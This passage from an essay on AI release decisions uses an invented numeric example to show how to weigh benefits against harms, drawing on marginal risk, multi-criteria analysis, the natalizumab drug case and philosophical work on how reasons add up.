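Training an AI model resembles building the plant. Suppose that the developer in the invented example spends 60 unrecoverable units on training. Before training, full release would yield a net 45 − 60 = −15 and release to vetted users would yield 50 − 60 = −10, so the developer should not train the model. Once the model is trained, the figures are 45 and 50. The 60 units are then irrelevant, and a manager who says that the company must release the model to justify what it spent is counting a sunk cost as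 a future benefit.

### Marginal risk and the symmetry rule

In the invented example so far, nobody else offers a similar model. If a rival did, some of the harm would happen anyway. The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds to the risk that other available systems already pose.

To estimate how much harm a new model would add, a developer first chooses a comparator, such as the most capable model that attackers can already get. Testers then try the same harmful tasks with the comparator and the new model. The developer estimates how much more harm the new model would make possible in practice and counts only that increase.

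Lee and colleagues offer a template for part of this argument. Its top claim is that a system is at least as safe as a named comparator. The developer must explain why the comparator is suitable, set in advance how much worse a result it would tolerate, and show with statistical confidence that the system stays within that margin. The paper applies the template to a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of two people scoring bids for public contracts. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the claim was that a person working with the model would do no worse than two people.

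In that pilot the model replaced a reviewer, so it added no harm if it matched the old arrangement. A newly released model usually joins the others already in use. Even if it is no more dangerous than any of them, it can add to the total harm, perhaps because it is cheaper or reaches people who had no access before. Being as safe as a comparator also means little if the comparator is unsafe, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that many existing systems never went through rigorous checks.

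Their template compares only safety. When a developer also wants to claim benefits, it needs a *symmetry rule*: if it leaves out harms that others would cause anyway, it must leave out benefits that others would supply anyway. Let *b* be the share of the benefits that would occur without the release, and *h* the share of the harms. If B and H are the totals before this adjustment, the net benefit is:

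V = (1 − b)B − (1 − h)H

Full release has a B of 115 and an H of 70. The table shows what different shares do to it.

| What would happen anyway | Benefit added | Harm added | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 115 | 70 | 45 |
| 80% of both | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| 80% of both, but the developer discounts only the harms | 115 | 14 | 101 |
| 80% of benefits, 20% of harms | 23 | 56 | −33 |
| 20% of benefits, 80% of harms | 92 | 14 | 78 |

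If a release would produce 115 units of benefit and 70 units of harm, its net value is 45 units. If 80% of both would occur anyway because a rival has a similar model, the net value falls to 9 units. A developer that discounts only the harms would instead calculate 101 units, more than double the original value, even though the rival's model should make the release matter less.

Unequal shares for benefits and harms can turn a net gain into a loss, whereas equal shares only shrink the gain. The last two rows show that unequal shares are sometimes correct. Suppose the rival offers its model only to vetted users, so hospitals and software companies already have most of the benefit while attackers have little help. Releasing a similar model to everyone would then add 23 units of benefit and 56 of harm. In the opposite case, attackers already have a stolen model that is too awkward for ordinary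 customers to use. Releasing a polished product would then give attackers little extra help but would benefit many other people.

Release timing can also affect benefits and harms differently. If a rival will release a similar model in six months, releasing now brings both forward by six months. The harms may be worse because defenders have less time to prepare, or the benefits may be larger if defenders start using the model before attackers have learned how.

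So the symmetry rule works best as a starting assumption that evidence can overturn. A developer has an incentive to believe that attackers could easily switch to another model and that its customers could not. It should use the same comparator for both claims. If it has tested how well attackers could do with a rival's model, it should also test how well medical researchers could do with that model.

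### An excuse open to everyone

Marginal risk can understate the total harm even when every developer measures it accurately. Suppose five developers have equally good models, and releasing any one of them would cause the full 70 units of harm. If each developer is sure the others will release, each can truthfully report in its safety case that its own release adds no harm, even though the releases together cause 70 units.

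The symmetry rule removes part of this excuse. If the five models are interchangeable, each developer's release also adds no benefit, so none can claim that the world needs its model. But a net benefit of zero is no reason to withhold a model either, so developers will probably release theirs for profit.

If each release is compared only with the one before it, no safety case shows the cumulative harm. If ten successive models each add 5 units of harm, each safety case shows an increase of 5, while the total rises by 50. A fixed baseline, such as the world without generative AI that Google uses, prevents this, but it becomes less realistic every year and can make a developer responsible for harm it has no power to prevent.

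Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the argument may be true even if it is used as an excuse. If the other four developers will release regardless, the fifth protects nobody by holding back. Anthropic uses the same argument against pausing alone. But the argument depends on a prediction about competitors, and each company's release helps make the others' predictions come true. A developer that relies on this prediction should give evidence that its rivals would release anyway, such as a product already on sale, rather than a general belief that somebody will.

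A regulator, by contrast, can stop all five developers, so it should compare a world in which they all release with one in which none does. The harm in that comparison is 70. The developers could use the same comparison if they had an agreement that each trusted the others to keep. A safety case can serve both developers and regulators by giving the result from both baselines. In the invented example, where 80% of the benefits and harms would occur anyway, it would report a net benefit of 9 for the developer's own decision and 45 for a decision that also covers its rivals.

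## Putting unlike benefits and harms on one scale

The invented example measures repaired software, medical research and the danger of a biological weapon in the same units. Real benefits and harms have no common unit, so someone has to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of another. Economists usually convert everything into money. Decision analysts use points, which they get by asking people how much each effect matters to them. Drug regulators mostly rely on a written judgement.

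### Money

*Cost-benefit analysis* gives every effect a value in money and adds up the results. Where an effect has no market price, analysts estimate people's *willingness to pay*, the most they would pay to get a benefit or avoid a harm. These estimates come from surveys or from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs.

The same method covers deaths. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that sum the *value of a statistical life*. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) put it at $9.6 million for analyses with a 2015 base year, and Acharya (2024) gives the department's figure for a 2025 base year as $14.2 million.

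EPA explains that such figures measure what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of anyone's life. They are therefore a poor guide to what someone would accept in return for taking on a large risk. They also depend on income, because a rich person can pay more than a poor person for the same safety.

Adding up money across people requires a rule for cases where some gain and others lose. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed what is now called the *Kaldor-Hicks test*. A decision passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. In the earlier variation on the invented example, small hospitals bear 30 units of harm from full release and get 5 units of benefit, a net loss of 25. Everyone else together gains 70. The others could pay the hospitals 25 and keep 45, so full release passes.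 PRAISE would require that payment or some equivalent help.

Defenders of the test can argue that a government makes thousands of decisions, so most people gain from some and lose from others, and taxes can correct the remaining imbalance. An AI developer has no tax system, and if the same hospitals lose each time it releases a model, their losses don't even out. The developer should report those losses separately from the total.

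### Points

*Multi-criteria decision analysis* (MCDA) measures benefits and harms in points instead of money. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the first complete account of it in 1976, according to *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual from 2009. Newer government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), describes a simple version that also fits the invented example.

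Analysts first list the options (here full release, release to vetted users and no release) and then the criteria, which are the effects that matter. On each criterion, the best option scores 100 and the worst scores 0, with the rest in between. For harms, the best option is the one that avoids the most harm. Scores usually follow a straight line, so an option halfway between the best and the worst gets 50. Sometimes a curve fits better, as in the 2009 manual's example, where extra office space adds a lot of value at first but less beyond about 250 square metres.

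The analysts can't add these scores yet, because 100 points for medical research may matter more or less than 100 points for avoiding a cyberattack. They first need *swing weights*, which reflect how much it would matter to move each criterion from its worst score to its best. A group of experts and decision-makers sets the weights by giving the most important swing a fixed number of points, here 60 for cyber defence, and rating the others against it.

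A swing weight depends on the options as well as on people's values. The 2024 guidance gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it doesn't help to choose between them. Similarly, a developer that has blocked biology in every version of its model should give biological harm almost no weight when choosing between those versions, however terrible such harm would be.

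Finally, the analysts multiply each score by its weight and add up the results:

| Criterion | Weight | Full release | Vetted users only | No release |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyber defence | 60 | 100 | 83 | 0 |
| Medical research | 30 | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| General work | 25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoiding cyber harm | 50 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Avoiding biological harm | 20 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Total (weight × score ÷ 100) | | 115 | 120 | 70 |

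Not releasing scores 70 because it avoids all the harm. Subtracting 70 from the other options' totals gives 45 and 50, the same net benefits as before. The net benefit formula is a weighted sum whose weights someone has already chosen.

Because people disagree about weights, the analysts then change them to see whether the ranking holds. Take the biology ability by itself and multiply its harm by a weight *w*:

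- Open access: 30 − 20w
- Vetted access: 10 − 2w

When w, the weight on biological harm, is 1, open access has a net benefit of 10 and vetted access has a net benefit of 8. Open access adds 20 units of benefit and 18w units of harm compared with vetted access, so vetted access is better once w exceeds about 1.11. Anyone who thinks biological harm is 12% worse than the developer assumed should choose vetted access. Open access is worse than no access once w exceeds 1.5, but vetted access stays better than no access until w reaches 5. The developer can be fairly confident that vetted access is better than withholding the ability, but not that open access is better than vetted access.

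The 2024 guidance has a similar example with four policy options. Changing the weights on the four criteria from 25, 50, 10 and 15 to 20, 60, 10 and 10 moves option C ahead of option A, by 83 points to 82.5. The guidance gives C a score of 40 on the first criterion in one table and 80 in the next, apparently by mistake. If C's score were 40, A would come first under both sets of weights, so analysts should test the scores as carefully as the weights.

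The British government allows multi-criteria decision analysis only for narrowing a long list of options. For the final choice, it requires cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

### When the points don't add up

A weighted sum lets good scores make up for bad ones, unless a separate rule rejects an option for a single harm. It requires *preferential independence*, meaning that how people would trade some criteria against each other must not depend on the levels of the rest. With three or more criteria, this must hold for every way of dividing them into two groups.

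Suppose a developer scores its biology ability on two criteria, breadth of access and strength of the filters that block dangerous requests. It assumes that more of each is better. If the filters work, the net benefits are the original 10 for open access and 8 for vetted access. If they are weak and the harm triples, the results change:

| Filters | Open access | Vetted access |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strong | 30 − 20 = 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
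| Weak | 30 − 60 = −30 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

Wider access is better with strong filters and much worse with weak ones. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't produce this pattern, because it would add the same amount for wider access whether the filters were strong or weak. The usual remedy is to score consequences, such as research benefits and weapons harm, instead of features of the release. The 2024 guidance recommends watching for experts who say their answer to a scoring question depends on another criterion.

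A similar problem arises when someone chooses several options at once. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes how analysts ranked five possible sites for American nuclear waste. The Department of Energy chose the sites ranked first, third and fifth for further study, and faced 46 lawsuits and a congressional investigation. The three highest-ranked sites may not make the best group of three, since studying two very similar sites wastes money. But when Keeney redid the analysis to find the best combination, the result still left out the fifth-ranked site. The department was free to depart from the ranking, but the published scores made it much harder to do so without a good reason.

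### Natalizumab

Natalizumab is a good test of these methods because it has a large, common benefit and a rare, terrible harm. Doctors use it for relapsing multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. The 2019 review *Monoclonal Antibodies in Multiple Sclerosis* reports that, compared with a placebo, natalizumab cut the yearly relapse rate by 68% and the chance of lasting disability getting worse by 42% in its main trial.

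The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, in 2004. In 2005 its makers suspended sales because patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection. Many people carry the PML virus, but it causes the disease only in people with weakened immune systems. PML kills about 20% of those who get it and seriously disables 40% of the survivors, according to *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*, a 2013 study.

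By 2006 researchers knew of three cases. One was a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disease, whose death doctors had first attributed to a brain tumour. The estimated risk was 1 in 1,000 after about 18 months of treatment. Patients wanted the drug back, and it returned to the American market that year under strict safety measures. The European Union approved it the same year for patients with highly active disease.

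As more people took natalizumab for longer, more of them got PML. By January 2010 there were 31 confirmed cases, 23 of them in patients who had taken the drug for more than two years. After consulting patients' organisations and reviewing the evidence, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks for patients with highly active disease, who had few other treatments. It also recommended clearer warnings.

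In *IMI WP5 Report 1:b:iv Benefit-Risk Wave 1 case study report*, Nixon, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) applied formal methods to the same decisions for PROTECT, a European project of regulators, universities and drug companies that the EMA coordinated. They wanted to test the methods, not to overrule the regulators. Using data from published trials, they compared natalizumab with a placebo and two older drugs over two years.

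One team followed PrOACT-URL, a general decision checklist that covers the problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences, trade-offs, uncertainty, risk tolerance and linked decisions. The team used multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) for the trade-offs. The other team used BRAT, a framework from the American drug industry, and added a simpler weighted sum. Both teams used the same data and weights, so the agreement between their results is weak evidence that either was right.

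The weights came from two representatives of a European patients' organisation. Nixon and colleagues asked them to think like a regulator deciding for patients, but they felt unable to and gave their own values instead. Each filled in a questionnaire, then they agreed on joint weights in a conference call. They gave one case of PML ten times the weight of one patient's lasting disability getting worse.

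Here is the weighted sum for natalizumab against the placebo, using the PML rate known after approval:

| Outcome | Weight per case | Change per 1,000 patients | Weight × change per patient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one relapse | 3.9 | 260 fewer | +1.014 |
| Worse lasting disability | 5.6 | 120 fewer | +0.672 |
| Reaction to infusion or injection | 2.8 | 56 more | −0.157 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 11.2 | 10 more | −0.112 |
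| PML | 55.9 | 1.5 more | −0.084 |
| Serious herpes infection | 6.7 | 10 more | −0.067 |
| Allergic reaction | 1.1 | 50 more | −0.055 |
| Total | | | +1.211 |

Natalizumab's total score is worth as much as sparing 31 patients in every 100 from relapse. Natalizumab also beat each of the older drugs by about 1.01. Progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) has more than half of the total weight, but it lowers the score less than infusion reactions do because it is so rare. About 23 patients in 1,000 would have to get PML, roughly 15 times the observed rate, to bring the total to zero. In their multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), Nixon and colleagues both doubled the PML rate and multiplied its weight by six, and natalizumab still came out ahead.

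Some of the weights are hard to believe. They imply that two infusion reactions are as bad as one patient's lasting disability getting worse. Nobody had compared the two directly; the patients' representatives had compared each with PML. Nixon and colleagues suspected that people struggle to compare a rare disaster with common complaints, and that patients might underrate a harm they had never experienced. A more sensible weight for infusion reactions would favor natalizumab, but a higher weight for PML would count against it.

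The first two rows may also count part of the benefit twice, because relapses can leave lasting disability. Leaving relapses out cuts the total to about 0.20, which is still positive, but also multiplying PML's weight by six lowers it to about −0.22. The positive result is therefore less secure than it appeared when relapses were included.

The two-year limit also matters because the risk of PML rises sharply after two years of treatment, so a sum that stops there is little help in deciding whether a patient should stay on the drug for five. In 2011 the drug's European label began to list antibodies to the virus, which a blood test can detect, as a risk factor for PML. Yet Krämer, Tenberge and colleagues (2017), in *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason for natalizumab*, reported that new cases were not declining even though doctors were sorting patients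 by risk.

The case study supports keeping natalizumab available for about two years of treatment, but it gives much less support for longer use. Nixon and colleagues observed that their weighted-sum methods gave PML, a rare but disastrous harm, less importance than regulators do by "balancing it all in the mind in one go". They weren't sure which approach was better, because people tend to overestimate rare events. An AI developer has the same problem when it compares a small chance of catastrophe with everyday usefulness, and it has no record of past cases from which to estimate that chance.

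### A table of reasons

The FDA accepts calculations like these, but they do not determine its decisions. The agency describes its approach in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). American law requires a drug to be safe and effective. Since every drug can have side effects, "safe" means that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

FDA reviewers fill in a table with four rows, covering the disease, the current treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. In each row, they put the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another, and then they write an overall conclusion. A company may also submit a calculation weighing the benefits against the risks, especially when the trade-offs are complex. The FDA advises planning the calculation early and settling on the method beforehand, partly to reduce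 confirmation bias.

The rows on the disease and current treatments affect how much risk the FDA accepts. It tolerates more risk from a drug for a serious disease without good treatments than from a preventive medicine for healthy people. For an AI model, the matching rows would cover the damage cyberattacks do now and the tools defenders already have.

The FDA considers patients' preferences, but it may still refuse a drug that some patients would gladly take if the drug would do more harm than good across all the intended patients and nobody can predict who would benefit. A developer has even less reason to rely on its keenest customers' acceptance of a model's risks, because many of the people at risk are not its customers.

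A table of reasons keeps a rare disaster visible, whereas PML almost disappears among the side effects in PROTECT's sum. The table also avoids giving a precise total based on doubtful weights. But it doesn't show how reviewers weighed benefits against harms, so readers can't tell how many cases of disability the FDA would accept to prevent one case of PML, or whether it treated two drugs alike. A developer could publish a table as the main argument, along with a calculation showing which weights would reverse the conclusion.

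### Values without a common measure

Some philosophers doubt that a correct set of weights always exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, a legal career with slightly more pay would be better than the musical one. But it doesn't seem to be, so the careers aren't equal either. Options related in this way are *incommensurable*.

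Raz thought that refusing to compare could even be part of valuing something. Suppose a stranger offers someone a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would find the offer insulting. Raz's explanation is that people who would weigh companionship against money are not capable of that kind of companionship, not that companionship is worth more than the money. Someone might object in the same way to putting a price on deaths from a biological weapon.

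The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that neither of two such options is better and that they aren't equal, but argues that people can still compare them. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and a small step up the line shouldn't suddenly make comparison impossible, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Chang calls the two artists "on a par". Some other philosophers think that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and others think that one option is better but nobody knows which.

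A practical reply to Raz is that people have to choose anyway, and their choices imply a trade-off. A developer that opens its model's biology ability to everyone acts as if w were at most 1.11, and one that limits it to vetted users acts as if w were at least 1.11. Nixon and colleagues did a similar calculation for natalizumab and found that withdrawing the drug implied treating one case of PML as being as bad as about 60 cases of worsening disability, six times the number the patients' representatives had given.

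Such calculations can expose inconsistency. If a developer's decision on one model implies that w is below 1.11 and its decision on another implies that w is above 3, the developer should explain the difference. But a choice also depends on what people believe at the time. When sales of natalizumab stopped in 2005, nobody knew how many more cases would appear, so the makers may have wanted time to find out rather than giving PML an extreme weight. Choosing an option also doesn't show that it is better, just as becoming a clarinettist doesn't show that music is the better career. The reply establishes that decision-makers can't escape trade-offs, but not that there is one correct rate of exchange.

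### Choosing between roughly comparable options

Suppose the developer and its critics can agree only that w lies between 0.8 and 1.6. The advantage of open over vetted access to the biology ability is 20 − 18w, which runs from +5.6 to −8.8 over that range, so neither option is better at every weight. That remains true if open access gains 2 units of benefit, because its advantage then runs from +7.6 to −6.8. Similarly, in Raz's example, a little more pay doesn't make law the better career. Open access would need more than 8.8 extra units to be better throughout the range.

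A rough comparison can still rule out options. Vetted access has a net benefit between 6.8 and 8.4, so withholding the ability is worse at every weight in the range. The developer therefore has a reason to release it in some form, even without knowing which form is better.

Philosophers disagree about whether choosing one of the remaining options can then be justified. If a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative, neither open nor vetted access qualifies. The economist Amartya Sen described a looser standard, which requires only that no alternative is better. Both options meet it. Chang would also allow either option if the two are on a par, but not if they are incomparable. Sen's standard is more workable for a developer, provided the developer admits that the calculation did not determine its choice.

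Under the looser standard, a series of acceptable choices can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the developer starts with open access and later switches to a vetted version 2 units worse than the original vetted option. The standard allows this because neither is better across the whole range of weights. The developer then switches to a version of open access 2 units worse than the original. The standard allows this too, but the result is worse than the starting point at every weight.

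The philosopher John Broome holds that someone who has chosen should stick to the choice or openly reject it. A developer can follow this advice by recording which option it chose, the range of weights it considered and its reason for choosing within that range. One good reason for restricting access would be that the developer can widen it later but can't take back what attackers have already learned. If the developer later wants to change course, it should compare the new option with every option it has considered, including the one it started with.

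## When one benefit is enough and when several must be added

Once benefits and harms are measured on one scale, a developer can check how much its case depends on each benefit. In the invented example, full release brings 115 units of benefit and 70 of harm. If a critic shows that the 30 units for medical research don't exist, the remaining 85 still outweigh the harm. If the critic instead disproves the 60 units for cyber defence, only 55 remain, and full release does more harm than good. Readers can't see this difference in a document that only lists the three benefits.

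### What makes a benefit sufficient

To see why a sufficient benefit can justify a release by itself, separate one ground, *k*, from the rest of the net benefit formula:

V(a) = Bₖ(a) − Σⱼ Hⱼ(a) + (all other benefits)

If Bₖ is larger than the total harm, the first two terms together are positive, and the release has a positive net benefit as long as the other benefits don't add up to less than zero. They can't if the developer has counted every bad effect as a harm, but it may have listed an effect as a benefit without checking. Suppose the cyber benefit is 80 and the total harm is 70, but the general work turns out to consist largely of fraudulent emails, with a net effect of −15. Counting that effect as a harm raises the total harm to 85, so the cyber benefit is no longer enough.

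A benefit can exceed the harm from the same ability without outweighing the other harms of release. In the original example, the cyber benefit of 60 exceeds the cyber harm of 50, but full release also brings 20 units of biological harm. A developer may compare benefits and harms one ability at a time if its list covers every harm. Here the differences are 10 for cyber, 10 for biology and 25 for general work, which add up to the same 45 as before.

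A sufficient benefit shows only that a release is better than no release. Suppose cyber defence is worth 80 under full release and 70 under release to vetted users, with everything else unchanged. Full release now has a sufficient benefit and a net benefit of 65. But release to vetted users has a net benefit of 70 + 10 − 10 = 70, so a developer that stopped after finding that full release had a sufficient benefit would pick the worse option.

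### The removal test

The *removal test* recalculates the total with one benefit left out and every harm still counted. The harms still count because the developer is releasing the same model, and only the claim about its usefulness has failed. Blocking an ability would remove its harm too, but it would also change what the developer is releasing.

Here are the results for full release, first with the original cyber benefit of 60 and then with one of 80:

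| Benefits that turn out to be real | Total benefit | Net benefit | Net benefit if cyber is 80 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three | 115 | 45 | 65 |
| Cyber and biology | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| Cyber and general work | 85 | 15 | 35 |
| Biology and general work | 55 | −15 | −15 |
| Cyber only | 60 | −10 | 10 |
| Biology only | 30 | −40 | −40 |
| General work only | 25 | −45 | −45 |

The original example is a cumulative case, since no single benefit reaches 70. The release needs cyber defence and at least one of the other two benefits, biology and general work. A reviewer who removed one benefit at a time would find that biology and general work are each dispensable, but would miss that the release cannot lose both. If the developer estimated both from the same survey of customers, the reviewer should remove them together, because a flaw in the survey would affect both estimates.

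With a cyber benefit of 80, cyber defence is enough on its own to outweigh the harms. It is also necessary, because the other two benefits total only 55. A sufficient benefit therefore makes the argument shorter, but a mistake about that benefit could still make the argument fail.

Most benefits shrink rather than vanish. In the original example, the cyber benefit could fall from 60 to 15 before the net benefit reached zero, if the other two benefits stayed the same. The defeater in the earlier variation cut the cyber benefit to 10, which made the net benefit slightly negative.

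The same benefit can be enough for one release but not for another. If only vetted users have access, total harm is 10 and the cyber benefit is 50, so a critic would have to disprove more than four fifths of the cyber benefit before the developer needed another benefit to justify the release.

### Independent and linked reasons

The removal test works best on *independent* reasons, each of which supports the conclusion even if the others are false. *Linked* reasons support the conclusion only if all of them are true. For example, the claim that the model helps defenders might rest on three statements: the model finds flaws, software companies can repair them, and hospitals install the repairs. If any of these is false, hospitals are no safer, so a developer that lists them as three separate benefits is counting one benefit three times.

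The philosopher Carl Wellman used the word "conduction" for reasoning that weighs independent reasons for and against something. In one of his examples, a parent should take a child to the cinema, although the lawn needs cutting, because the film is ideal for children and will be gone the next day. Trudy Govier later developed the idea into a way of assessing arguments. A reader checks whether each reason is acceptable and relevant, looks for opposing reasons the writer left out, and then judges whether the reasons in favour outweigh those against. This last step is similar to the judgement FDA reviewers make when they fill in their table.

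Logicians who wanted a computer to carry out that step had to say how reasons combine, a problem they call the *accrual* of reasons. According to Verheij, the philosopher John Pollock found accrual a natural idea but denied that it exists. Verheij disagreed, and built a formal system in which a group of arguments can defeat another group even if each argument in the first would lose on its own.

Prakken's *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* proposes three principles for combining reasons. First, several reasons together can be weaker than one of them alone. Second, someone who has weighed reasons together must not then use them again separately. Third, a flawed reason must not add to the total. A release document breaks the third principle when it keeps a doubtful benefit on the list because the benefit "adds to the overall picture". If the evidence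 for the biology benefit fails, that benefit adds nothing to the total.

In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton instead set a standard of proof for each disputed statement. That suits the factual claims in a release document. For example, the developer can settle whether hospitals install software patches in time before anyone weighs the benefit to cyber defence against the risk of biological weapons.

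A standard that compares single arguments suits the final decision less well. Suppose the strongest argument for release must outweigh the strongest argument against it. Full release would pass, because its largest benefit is 60 and its largest harm is 50. It would still pass with ten separate harms of 50. But if the writer merged the cyber and biological harms into one argument worth 70, full release would fail. The result would depend on how the writer divided the harms, which is a good reason to compare totals.

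### Do benefits simply add up?

The removal test assumes that taking away one benefit doesn't change the value of the others, so the total is a plain sum. Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* uses a toll bridge to show why this is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Crossing costs $25, and there is a cinema and a restaurant on the other side. Say the film is worth $20 to someone and the meal $15. Neither is worth the toll alone, but together they are worth $35, so the person should cross. Now suppose the restaurant's only sitting is during the film. Both are still reasons to cross, but the person can have only one, worth at most $20, so they should not cross.

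Benefits of an AI release can compete in the same way. A hospital's only computer specialist might have time to use the model to repair software or to set up a research project, but not both. A developer that counts both benefits in full is assuming that the hospital has a second specialist.

Benefits can also overlap. *“Adding Up” Reasons* (Nair 2021) includes the economist Itai Sher's example of a medical treatment among several cases where simple addition fails. One reason to take the treatment is that it would prolong the patient's life by at least one year, and another is that it would prolong it by at least two. Adding the two reasons counts the first year twice.

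In the invented example, suppose 25 of the 30 units for medical research come from keeping laboratory computers running, which the cyber estimate already includes. Cyber and medical research together are then worth 60 + 30 − 25 = 65, and all three benefits total 90 instead of 115. The total harm is 70, so full release still has a net benefit of 20. But the case now needs the benefit from general work, which it didn't need before, because the other two no longer outweigh the harm. Overlap can therefore change which benefits the case depends on without changing the decision.

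Two reasons together are sometimes weaker than either one alone. Prakken's example is a jogger for whom heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home. The combination may be less unpleasant than heat or rain alone, and for another jogger it may even be a reason to go out. Adding fixed weights can't produce that last result, because the sum of two negative numbers is always negative.

#### The additive fallacy

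The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected to adding up moral factors in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that he was criticizing an argument by James Rachels about two men who each plan to drown a young cousin. Smith holds his cousin under the water, while Jones finds his cousin already unconscious in the bath and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

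Kagan named the mistake in *The additive fallacy* (1988). Rachels had assumed that if a factor makes no difference in one pair of cases, it makes none anywhere. Kagan argued that this follows only if the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor, and he asked why it should be a sum rather than, say, a product.

A developer could make the same mistake by testing a model that has the biology ability against one that lacks it, with both behind strong filters. If the filters block the extra harm the ability would cause, the test will find no difference in harm, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the ability is harmless.

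The removal test can go wrong for this reason too. Suppose 10 of the 30 units of medical benefit depend on laboratories having secure computers, which they get only through the cyber benefit. If the cyber benefit disappears, the developer loses 70 units instead of 60, leaving 45 instead of 55.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defends addition by attributing its apparent failures to careless counting. Under a naive rule, the value of X and Y together is always the value of X plus the value of Y. But if Y is X itself, the two together are just X, so the value of X would have to be twice itself, which is possible only if X is worth nothing. The rule fails because it counts the shared part twice. Brown instead adds to the value of X only the value of the part of Y that doesn't overlap it, and suggests that "naive additive fallacy" would be a better name for the error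 Kagan described.

Brown also argues that the corrected rule says very little when the parts can't exist on their own, because someone can nearly always assign values to them that produce the right total. It says more about things like a bicycle, whose pedals can exist without the rest. Abilities of a model are closer to pedals, since a developer can often release one without the others. It can therefore measure the benefit of each ability alone, measure the benefit of both together, and enter any difference on a separate line:

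Benefit of both = benefit of cyber alone + benefit of biology alone + interaction

The interaction is negative when the two compete or overlap and positive when one makes the other more useful.

#### Which reasons can be added?

Nair suggests adding only reasons that don't derive from other reasons. Crossing the bridge is a means to seeing the film or eating the meal, so the film and the meal are what someone should value. This explains the evening when both happen at once, because a person can't do both. Nair admits that it explains the first evening less well. The reasons to cross are just as derivative then, but they do add up.

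The suggestion is still a useful rule of thumb for developers. They should count outcomes that people want for their own sake, such as illnesses avoided, and check that these can all happen together. Schwarz defends addition in *Is value additive?*, though he says it is unpopular in both ethics and economics. He also starts from things that people desire for their own sake, such as freedom from pain.

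*A dilemma for reasons additivity*, by Keeling, raises a more technical objection. In the model it criticises, each factor scores +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and someone should act if the weighted total is above zero. Take two factors with weights w₁ and w₂. If only the first is present, the total is w₁ − w₂. If only the second is present, it is w₂ − w₁. One total is the negative of the other, so they can't both be above zero or both below it. They can match only if the weights are equal, which makes both totals zero. If a total of zero counts in favour of acting, the model can describe cases where either factor is enough but not cases where both are needed. If it counts against acting, the model can describe only the cases where both are needed.

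Keeling argues that the model cannot be plausibly repaired. The net benefit formula avoids the problem because it counts a missing benefit as zero, not as a harm, and requires the total benefit to exceed the total harm. If a film is worth $20 and a meal is worth $15, it takes both to justify a $25 toll, but either is enough to justify a $10 toll.

#### Adding evidence is different from adding benefits

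Two trials showing that a model helps defenders are evidence of the same benefit. They should make the developer more confident in the estimate of 60 units, but they don't double the benefit to 120.

Evidence can also be double counted. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% chance that the benefit is real, and each trial's result is three times as likely if it is real than if it is not. After one trial the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. After two independent trials they are 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second trial only reanalysed data from the first, the odds should stay at 3 to 1. Nair measures the support that evidence gives by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is 3 for each trial here, so the support from independent trials adds up.

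Pieces of evidence can undermine each other even when each is good evidence on its own. In an example that Nair takes from the philosopher John Horty, each of two symptoms points to a different disease, and the same drug treats both diseases. But a patient with both symptoms probably has a third disease, which the drug doesn't treat.

### When a stated benefit turns out to be false

American courts often have to decide what happens when a government agency gives several grounds for a decision and one of them is bad. John Roberts, later Chief Justice of the United States, stated the usual answer in his opinion in *BDPCS, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Roberts, 2003). In 1996, BDPCS won 17 radio licences at auction with bids of nearly $874 million, then failed to make the down payment. The Commission auctioned the licences again and charged BDPCS a penalty of about $67.7 million.

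BDPCS asked the Commission to reconsider, and more than a year later it added new legal arguments. The Commission dismissed these because they were late and because BDPCS had not first raised them with the Commission's wireless bureau. It also rejected them on their merits. In court, BDPCS argued that the Commission was wrong on the merits.

Roberts held that this made no difference, because both procedural grounds were valid. A court will uphold a decision if any one of the agency's grounds is valid, unless someone shows that the agency would not have acted on that ground alone.

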